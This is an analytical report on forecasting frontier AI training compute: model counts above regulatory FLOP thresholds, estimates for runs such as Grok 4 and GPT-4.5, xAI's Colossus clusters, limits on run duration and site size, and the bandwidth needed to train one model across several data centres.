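The range of historical values depends on what counts as an outlier. Kumar and Manning discarded the 2018 value of 78% and took the normal range to be about 10–50%. They also removed the AlphaGo family of game-playing systems, as earlier studies had done. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that the AlphaGo models of 2017 took over ten times as much compute as anything before them. Leaving out such cases is reasonable for counting typical models but harder to justify for predicting the largest run, because very large runs come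 from a single developer being far ahead of the rest.

### From 2023 to 2024

Training GPT-4o, the largest recorded run of 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter less than Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023. If that was 10% of the compute used to train all models released in 2024, the total was about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.8 times the 2023 total. The largest run's share fell from 37% to 10%, so an estimator who knew the 2024 total exactly but used the 2023 share would have predicted a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost four times the estimate for GPT-4o.

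The 10% figure looks about right. The 2024 releases on Epoch AI's list that have estimates add up to roughly 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, not counting models below 10^25. Several were about as large as GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched it at 3.8 × 10^25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus took 3.6 × 10^25 each, and xAI's Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25. The GPT-4o estimate relies on benchmark scores, but Llama's follows from its published size and training data, so the largest run can't have been much smaller than 3.8 × 10^25.

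Release dates explain much of the fall, though. If GPT-4.5 counted toward 2024, when OpenAI probably trained it, that year's share would be 14% using the benchmark-based estimate of its training compute, or 34–46% using the better-supported hardware estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. No recorded 2024 release came close, but GPT-4.5 probably passed that level in 2024, before its release.

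### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning begin with the growth of all AI compute, for training and every other use. The recorded training compute of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, and they assume that other uses grew at the same rate. Their second source is Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, in which compute grows 3.4-fold a year. They average the two rates, giving Dean's three times the weight, to get about 4.1-fold a year, and add random variation around that figure. They describe the weighting as subjective. It matters a lot because, over the three years from 2023 to 2026, growth of 6.3-fold a year gives a total more than six times as large as growth of 3.4-fold.

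Next they allot 40% of total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The 40% also comes from Dean, who applied it to training in general. It seems far too high for released models alone, given that OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. The error should have little effect on the results, because the forecast grows from the recorded 2023 total for released models, so a constant percentage cancels out and only the later drop to 30% matters.

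In the third step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest run. For each year, it draws the largest model's share from between 5% and 50% and multiplies it by total training compute. Kumar and Manning extended the range below the lowest historical values because low shares strongly affect the number of models.

Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. When they plotted the historical data on logarithmic scales, the points for each year fell roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to the formula:

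**A(x) = x^k**

Here x is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and A(x) is the fraction of all training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. A(1) is 1 because it covers every model. The exponent k determines how much compute smaller models get. When k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, the next factor of ten gets 9%, and the one after that 0.9%. The 2023 data fit this closely, with 90%, 8.6% and 1%. Historical values of k lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the simulation samples k from that range. It then picks models at random within each size band until their compute adds up to the band's total, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a median and a 90% range.

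### Why a low share means many large models

If the largest run takes 50% of the year's training compute, at most one other model can be as large. If it takes 5%, the other 95% must be split among at least 19 models, since none can be larger than the largest run. In practice there will be many more than 19, because most models are smaller.

The size formula makes this more precise. With k = 1, adding up the models of each size gives a simple approximation:

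**number of models within a factor r of the largest ≈ ln(r) ÷ largest model share**

For a factor of ten, ln(r) is 2.3, so a share of 50% implies about 5 models and a share of 5% implies about 46. Kumar and Manning get 5 and 56 in a similar example, where they give every model in a band the same typical size. The approximation is reasonably close to the database counts, giving 5 models for 2020, 15 for 2022 and 6 for 2023, compared with 7, 16 and 11 in the database.

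Kumar and Manning expect the share to fall because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had begun to do alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They therefore drew the shares for 2025–2028 from a distribution centered on about 16%, whereas a uniform distribution over the same range would center on 27.5%. This choice had little effect on their forecast of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 with the lower shares and 21 with the higher ones. It has a larger effect on an estimate of the largest run, which is 1.7 times as large with the higher center.

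Early evidence from 2025 suggests that the share wasn't falling. Training Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60% of the total for models on Epoch AI's list that were released in the first half of that year and have compute estimates. Using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 lowers this to 44–51%. The list has no estimates for five other models from those months, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true share was lower. But it would be as low as 16% only if those five averaged about 4 × 10^26 FLOP each, nearly as much as Grok 3. One developer's large cluster seems to have raised the share more than new competitors lowered it, at least for half a year.

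### The size of run that the forecast implies

Kumar and Manning publish counts of models rather than the size of the largest run, but that size can be estimated from their inputs. The 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, growing 4.1-fold a year, reaches 2.3 × 10^27 in 2025 and 9.3 × 10^27 in 2026. If the largest run uses 16% of each year's total, it is about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 1.5 × 10^27 in 2026. Applying the approximation above to these sizes reproduces the published median counts to within about one model, which suggests that the reconstruction is sound.

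The 2025 result agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released that July, of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of 1.4. For 2026, uncertainty about the share alone gives a range of roughly 6 × 10^26 to 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The choice of growth rate adds further uncertainty. The central estimate for 2026 would be 8 × 10^26 FLOP if compute grew 3.4-fold a year, and 5 × 10^27 if it grew 6.3-fold.

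### The backtest

Kumar and Manning checked their model by running it for 2020–2023 and comparing the results with the database. Each cell below gives the recorded number of AI models, followed by the 90% range from Kumar and Manning's model.

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
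| 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

All twelve recorded values fall within the ranges, as do twelve more for the number of models within various distances of the largest. Kumar and Manning call this "considerable evidence" that their future ranges will hold, which seems too strong. They chose the ranges for the share and for k after looking at data from the same years, so the backtest is better evidence that the model can describe the past than that it can predict the future. Four of the twelve cells in the table are also zeros, which the model was almost certain to get right. And some of the ranges are very wide. For 2023, the range for the number of models within about a factor of three of the largest was 2 to 18.

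A better test is 2024, which Kumar and Manning did not use for fitting. Their model gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24. But they had fixed the largest run of 2024 at GPT-4o's recorded size. With a 16% share instead, the approximation gives a largest run of 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP and only about 18 AI models above the threshold. That count is still a decent forecast, even though the largest run is more than twice the recorded size. An accurate count is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of the largest run is right.

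The estimate of the share rests on only about six usable yearly values, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge, and the database they come from is incomplete. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had specific compute estimates. These gaps seriously affect counts of small models but have little effect on the largest model's share. If there were four times as many models as recorded with training compute two to three orders of magnitude below the largest, they would account for about 4% of all training compute instead of 1%.

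Missing large models cause larger errors. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had compute estimates, and each sizable model without one makes the total too small and the largest run's share too high. Rahman and colleagues point out that companies may also train large models without announcing them. If such a model were the year's largest run, the recorded share would be that of a smaller run.

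### Starting from the largest run instead

A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published its own forecast of model counts. It works in the opposite order, first projecting the largest run with the spending-based version of the hardware formula and then filling in the smaller models.

The projection starts from a cluster that cost about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. An H100 cost roughly $24,000–48,000 including its share of servers and networking, so $3 billion would buy about 88,000 of them. At 50% utilization in 16-bit precision, over the 100 days that Epoch AI assumes for a large run, they would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 3. The projection then assumes that spending grows about threefold a year, chips deliver more computation per dollar, and runs get longer. Together these trends multiply the largest run's compute by 4.6 each year, and by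 2030 the run requires a $200 billion cluster.

The counts also depend on the number of notable models released each year, which rises to 162 in 2030, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which rises to 11. Epoch AI spreads the models across sizes to match these numbers, following the pattern of 2010–2024.

This method yields a largest model share of 20%, because total training compute comes out at about five times the largest run. The approximation from the previous method gives 21% for 11 models near the frontier, so the two forecasts agree on how the share relates to the number of competitors. However, both draw on the same database, so their agreement about the typical share is not independent confirmation. The share remains uncertain. One of Epoch AI's alternative scenarios has 3 models near the frontier in 2030 and another has 56, which would correspond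 to shares of very roughly 77% and 4%.

Epoch AI also used the total to check its estimate of the largest run. In an earlier draft, the biggest cluster of 2030 cost $300 billion. Training all the other models as well would have taken more electricity than seemed plausible, so Epoch AI cut the figure to $200 billion. Even then, training would use about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half the power that forecasters expected all AI to use. Anyone with a good projection of the largest run can apply the same test by dividing it by a plausible share of the total and checking whether the world could supply the result.

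Its backtest was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it used only data from before a cutoff to predict what came after. The predicted numbers of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. The backtest used a simpler version of the model, which extended the trend in compute directly instead of deriving it from spending.

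### The forecasts and the latest counts

The table gives median forecasts of the number of models released by the end of each year, with Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | Above 10^27, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 | 2 (0–5) |
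| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – | 27 (9–56) |

Early counts fit the forecast for the EU's threshold of 10^25. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold, already more than the low end of the forecast range for the end of that year, and another 22 that might have passed it. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, about two new models a month passed the threshold in 2024. That pace would have brought the count to around 45 by December 2025, the same as the median forecast. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens more would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which also fits the forecast.

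The higher thresholds are harder to judge. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all released in 2025, have published estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is tentative. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the hardware estimate is right. A count of three or four is at the low end of Kumar and Manning's range and well below Epoch AI's 10. Some of the shortfall may be real. Transformer reported that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which gave competitors little reason to match its size.

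Both forecasts put the first models above 10^27 FLOP around 2026. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half that size. Taken literally, this would mean the largest run had not grown in over a year.

A lack of information is the likelier explanation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed models in a selection of leading models, including every closed model from 2026. A model without an estimate can't be counted as above 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, however large it is. One contributor to the online discussion *my picture of the present in ai* argued that Anthropic's Mythos and a model known as Spud were plausibly the first big enough to make full use of 10^27 FLOP. If so, the forecast median of two may turn out to be about right, but the public database can't confirm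 it.

Regulators may know more. The European Commission has received information from developers since August 2025. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand more information and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. According to Orrick, California's law requires a state agency to review each year how advances in computing affect the law's threshold.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest run. In their forecast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14–16 a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps rising. That stability follows almost directly from their assumption that the largest model's share of compute has the same distribution every year, since a share of 16% always implies about 15 such models. If the share returned to 46%, as in GPT-3's year, the moving threshold would cover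 about five models.

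## xAI's Colossus: one developer with most of its chips in one place

xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading American developers, yet its Grok 4 model had the largest training run with a published estimate. Elon Musk started the company in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought it and renamed it SpaceXAI. While OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips in many places, xAI built most of its capacity on two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX has disclosed many of the chip counts, so outsiders can apply the hardware formula to xAI with less guesswork than usual.

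### From 100,000 chips to more than a million

The first campus, Colossus 1, opened in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Building it took 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). xAI had added another 100,000 Hoppers by February 2025, and then added 30,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The first phase of Colossus 2 followed in October 2025 with 110,000 Blackwells, which matched the computing capacity of all of Colossus 1.

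| Date | Colossus 1 (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | – |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| December 2025 | 276,000 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 276,000 | 560,000 |
| August 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |

At the end of 2025 the two campuses held about 554,000 H100e, or about 90% of xAI's total. Epoch AI estimated that total in September 2026 at 615,000, with a 90% range of 551,000 to 700,000. The current version of its model gives 635,000, because it includes a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. Most of xAI's other chips are probably rented. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle, and it may still have that cluster.

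The 90% is split across two campuses, though, each with only about 45% of xAI's chips. A year earlier, Colossus 1 alone held around 167,000 of xAI's estimated 203,000 H100e, or 82%. xAI therefore came closest to having all its chips in one place in late 2024 and early 2025, when it trained Grok 3 and at least part of Grok 4.

### A hundred days on 200,000 chips

Suppose xAI had used all of Colossus 1, as it stood in February 2025, for a single run of 100 days. That is 480 million chip-hours. With the H100's BF16 peak and 30% utilization, the hardware formula gives:

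**200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP**

At 40% utilization the run would be 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would be 8.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, so the calculation at 30% seems to match closely.

The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed 246 million H100-hours when it estimated the cost and electricity use of training Grok 4, about half of the 480 million above. The chips would have to average 57% of their BF16 peak to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours. At the usual 30–50%, they would reach only 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Doing some of the work in FP8, which has a higher peak, could close the gap.

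### How solid the Grok estimates are

Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision" and bases it on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. In one such statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk said that Grok 3's pretraining had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so ten times that is 3 × 10^26, about a third less than the 4.6 × 10^26 estimate. Musk may have been rounding, and his statement excludes post-training.

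Colossus could have performed the higher figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP before Grok 3's release. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 135 days to do so, and roughly five and a half months passed between the opening of Colossus 1 and the release. The run would have needed nearly all of the original chips for most of that period, or some of the second 100,000 as they arrived.

The Grok 4 estimate is less direct, because Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. Its other figures for Grok 4, a cost of $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, aren't independent evidence of the run's size, because Epoch AI calculated both from the same 246 million chip-hours.

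*Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. That ratio alone doesn't give the size of the stage, but xAI also indicated at the launch that the two models had about the same amount of pretraining. If so, the difference between the two models' total training compute, 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is nine-tenths of Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute. The full amount would then be about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9% of Grok 4's total.

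That 9% is very uncertain, because it depends on a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. It is also a poor guide to chip time, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI has assumed 5–20% utilization for this kind of training. If reinforcement learning took half of the 246 million hours at 10% utilization, and pretraining took the other half at 40%, the total would be only 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with reinforcement learning contributing a fifth of it. A run with the same chip-hours could be less than half the published size, depending on how xAI divided them.

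The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 was 185 million chip-hours, and Grok 4 used only about a third more. The published FLOP figures suggest a much larger gap, with 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, a ratio of about eight. Grok 4 was probably still the larger run, but GPT-4.5's chip count alone is uncertain enough that GPT-4.5 could have been larger.

### Why a smaller developer could hold the record

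xAI had little of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take a quarter to go from sale to service. xAI's 615,000 would be about 4% of that, compared with 11% for OpenAI.

Comparing each developer's record run with the chip time it had available shows how xAI made up for this. OpenAI's 2024 cloud spending was enough to rent about 3.2 billion H100-hours. For xAI, the relevant period is roughly the year before Grok 4's release in July 2025. If Colossus 1 grew steadily from 100,000 to 200,000 chips between September 2024 and February 2025 and then stayed at that size, it supplied about 1.3 billion hours. Epoch AI's central estimate is that xAI also rented about 34,000 chips at the end of 2024, which would add 0.3 billion hours.

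| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Year to July 2025 |
| Chip time available | 3.2 billion hours | 1.6 billion hours |
| Largest run | GPT-4.5, 185 million hours | Grok 4, 246 million hours |
| Run's share of chip time | 6% | 16% |
| Largest known site's share of the developer's chips, around the end of 2024 | 15% | 82% |

xAI had half as much chip time and put more than two and a half times as large a share of it into one run. It could do that partly because it had fewer customers to serve. Epoch AI thinks xAI probably spent less on inference than on R&D in 2024, and most of the cost of revenue that SpaceX reports for its AI segment that year was probably the cost of running X, the social network.

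Having the chips in one place also made a large run easier. In January 2025, the biggest OpenAI site in Epoch AI's records, in Goodyear, Arizona, had about 58,000 H100e, and GPT-4.5 needed more than one cluster. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in February 2025. That September, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called it the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google, which trains across data centers. A contiguity factor of one is therefore a reasonable assumption for Grok 4. Its 246 million chip-hours would take 51 days on 200,000 chips, so the cluster could have completed a run about twice as large in the 100 days assumed above.

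The 16% depends on the period chosen. Colossus 2 opened in October 2025, which raised xAI's average fleet for the calendar year to roughly 330,000 to 370,000 H100e, and Grok 4's chip-hours are only about 8% of that year's total. If xAI built Grok 4 on the pretrained model behind Grok 3, it also did much of the work in 2024. Applying 16% to xAI's 2025 compute would have predicted a run of about 500 million chip-hours, which is larger than any known xAI release from that year.

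xAI's lead in contiguity was also shrinking. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 39% of its chips, not far below the 45% at Colossus 2.

### Colossus 2 and the wait for Grok 5

In 2026 xAI gained far more hardware and spread it over more uses. On April 8, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100e that month. An equal split would give each model 80,000, fewer than xAI had for Grok 3. The larger models surely got more, but because seven models shared the site, its total capacity is too high an estimate for any single run.

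In November 2025 Musk described Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, twice the size of the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. To estimate training FLOP from these parameter counts, an outsider would also need the number of training tokens. If Grok 5 uses only some of its parameters for each token, as most recent large models do, the estimate should use the number of parameters active per token instead of the full 6 trillion.

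SpaceX confirmed in its May 2026 filing to go public that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which also describes agreements to rent Anthropic capacity at both campuses for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so xAI could in principle take the chips back for a larger run of its own.

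These rentals make the developer's share much smaller than its owner's. Epoch AI subtracted Colossus 1 and calculated that about 1.1 million of the two campuses' 1.4 million H100e remained available to xAI in mid-2026. But 凤凰网 reports that the agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 GPUs, and Colossus 1 has about 230,000. If the other 95,000 are Blackwells at Colossus 2, they amount to 240,000 H100e, leaving xAI with about 870,000. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October, which would reduce this to around 600,000. The startup Reflection AI has a smaller deal. Without further expansion, xAI would have had about as much compute for its own work in late 2026 as at the end of 2025, even though its two campuses had grown two and a half times. It also shares that compute with Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026.

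Grok 5 missed its target of the first quarter of 2026 and remained unreleased in early December. Meanwhile, xAI continued the older series, releasing Grok 4.6 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and begun reinforcement learning, and suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) attributes Grok 4.8's delay partly to a rewrite of xAI's software for reinforcement learning and inference. 凤凰网 puts the whole rewrite, including the training software, at six to eight months.

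xAI may already have done more computation on Grok 5 than on Grok 4, but it has published nothing that would settle the matter. The delay is at least a warning against relying on the hardware formula alone, because a developer with a million H100e can still lose months to software.

### How long a run can last

A developer can also enlarge a run by training for longer. At 30% utilization, 200,000 H100s would perform 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and about 1.3 × 10^27 in 8.6 months. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

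Longer runs have a cost besides the chip time. A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and worse algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. A simple version of the trade-off, in which the developer can't change either one after starting, is:

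**effective compute ∝ d × e^(−g × d)**

Here d is the run's duration in years, and effective compute is computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The combined growth rate g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year. The expression is largest when d = 1/g, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at the same rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

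By the same formula, a 100-day run gets 71% of the maximum effective compute, and a six-month run gets 94%. Extending a run from six months to the 8.6-month limit would occupy the cluster for over 40% longer but add only about 6% more effective compute. A developer with other uses for its chips would probably stop well before the theoretical limit, which is one reason to be wary of extending the trend in duration to 2027.

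Nearly all of the pressure to keep runs short comes from improving algorithms. If chips were the only thing improving, the best duration would be about 40 months. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be under six months. The best duration therefore depends on how much a developer can change during a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate. Developers can also adopt new methods between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or between rounds of reinforcement learning. If "the run" includes all the work on one model, it could reasonably last longer than nine months, because the developer doesn't choose all its methods at the start.

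### The largest single site

The size of the largest campus limits how much compute a run of fixed duration can use on one campus. Epoch AI has tracked that size since August 2024 and finds that it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. When Epoch varied the data to allow for errors in capacity and dates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
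|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
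| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

Epoch AI recorded the last entry as a projection, but its *Colossus 2* (2026) listed the site at that capacity in August, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still called it the world's largest in November. New Carlisle, however, has the most power available to computing equipment, with about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). New Carlisle's Amazon chips do less computation per watt.

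Colossus 1 was the largest site for nine months, from September 2024 to June 2025, which covers Grok 3's training and most of the time before Grok 4's release. After that, the size of the largest site grew more than fivefold, from 200,000 to 1.1 million H100e, but there is no published estimate of a training run larger than Grok 4's. Bigger sites make larger training runs possible, but developers have also used them to serve customers, to work on several models at once and, at Colossus, to rent out capacity.

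If the largest run kept pace with the largest site and runs also kept getting longer, the largest run's compute would grow 3.3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI's forecast of model counts had the largest run growing at the same rate, although it started from spending. Once runs stop getting longer, growth on a single site would fall to about 3.3 times a year. Growth in the size of the largest site may also pause. Epoch AI expects no data center to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, though Colossus 2 could reach 1.8 million H100e early that year. Sites of 3.5 million H100e or more could then return the largest site to its growth trend by early 2028.

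A developer that wants a larger run before then could connect several campuses. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon, but developers have already done it with smaller runs.

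## Training one model across several sites

Two campuses can train one model together if the link between them carries enough data quickly enough for the way the developer divides the work. "Decentralized training" can mean one company coordinating its own distant data centers or volunteers pooling chips over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, reserves "distributed" for the company's version, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also distinguishes the two. Only the company's version matters here, because volunteers have far too few chips for the largest run.

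### What the chips exchange

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers split the work across chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways of doing this, which produce very different amounts of data traffic.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. At each training step, the groups split a batch of tokens, and each group computes a gradient from its share. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to adjust that parameter. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they need to communicate only once per step.

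Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the result for every token, and the chips have to add up their parts before the next layer can start. They do this in every layer on the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, and again on the backward pass, which produces the gradients.

Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the model. Each group sends its results for each token to the group with the next layers, and gradients travel back in the opposite direction. Developers split the batch into small pieces so that later groups don't sit idle while earlier ones work.

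Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It spreads the parameters across chips and sends each token's data to the chips that hold the parameters used for that token, typically at every layer.

### Two trillion parameters on two sites

Suppose a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has 2 trillion parameters in 100 layers with a width of 50,000. Each training step takes 30 seconds and processes 60 million tokens, close to the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. About 60,000 H100s at 40% utilization could sustain that pace, so the example is similar in scale to GPT-4.5. The developer splits the job between two sites, which exchange numbers stored in two bytes each. The formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the traffic in each direction.

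| Method used between the sites | When the sites communicate | Data per step | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Once per step | 4 terabytes | 1.1 Tbit/s |
| Pipeline parallelism | For each piece of the batch, at one boundary | 6 terabytes | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Tensor parallelism | In every layer, on both passes | 1,200 terabytes | 320 Tbit/s |

With data parallelism, two trillion gradients of 16 bits each make 32 trillion bits. Sending them in 30 seconds requires a bandwidth of about 1.1 trillion bits per second.

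Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km and 10 to go there and back. Data parallelism incurs that round-trip delay about once per step, which adds 0.03% to a 30-second step. Tensor parallelism requires about 200 sequential exchanges for each piece of the batch. At 5 milliseconds each, these would add a second of waiting. Inside a server, where an exchange among eight chips takes around 10 microseconds, they add about 2 milliseconds.

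Tensor parallelism is therefore unworkable over long distances, but pipeline parallelism might be feasible. In this example it needs only about 50% more bandwidth than data parallelism, and it could need less for a sparse model with narrower layers. However, its traffic grows with every token, and any delay holds up the second site, which has nothing to work on until the first site's results arrive. With data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients, whose size doesn't depend on how many tokens went into them. A developer can therefore reduce the average traffic by processing more tokens between exchanges, which makes data parallelism the natural choice between distant sites.

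The 1.1 Tbit/s is an average over the whole step. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites can't finish exchanging gradients until the backward pass is over, so part of the exchange delays the next step. Limiting the exchange to 5% of the step, or 1.5 seconds, would require about 21 Tbit/s. The equipment described in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sends 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s through each pair of optical fibers, which is more than twice that rate.

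If the sites synchronized only every 100 steps (50 minutes), the average data rate would fall to about 11 Gbit/s, close to the 10 Gbit/s that Epoch AI uses as its example of a company's ordinary internet connection. But the two copies of the model would drift apart between synchronizations, so the developer would need a different training method that can merge them.

### Runs that developers have split

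Google has the longest record of multi-site training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. If this refers to Gemini Ultra, the largest recorded run of 2023 already used more than one data center.

Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings. It guesses that the run took 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have occupied 2 to 20 "pods" of 8,960 Google chips each for 100 days. It suspects that the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on one campus. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses.

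Those descriptions cover very different distances. A signal takes 25 microseconds to travel through fiber between buildings 5 km apart, not much more than the delay inside a server, but several milliseconds between campuses in different states. Gemini is good evidence that a frontier run can extend beyond one building and probably beyond one campus, but weak evidence about runs that span 1,000 km.

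The public evidence on GPT-4.5 is even thinner. The run needed more than one cluster, but those clusters could have been next door to each other. In slides on multi-site training, Kryś, Sharma and Egan list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and give power constraints, with a question mark, as the motive. Dylan Patel of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis told Transformer that the behavior of Microsoft and OpenAI suggested they had worked out how to train across data centers. He also said that Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fiber companies. Spending that much shows that Microsoft is serious about connecting its data centers, though fiber also carries ordinary cloud traffic.

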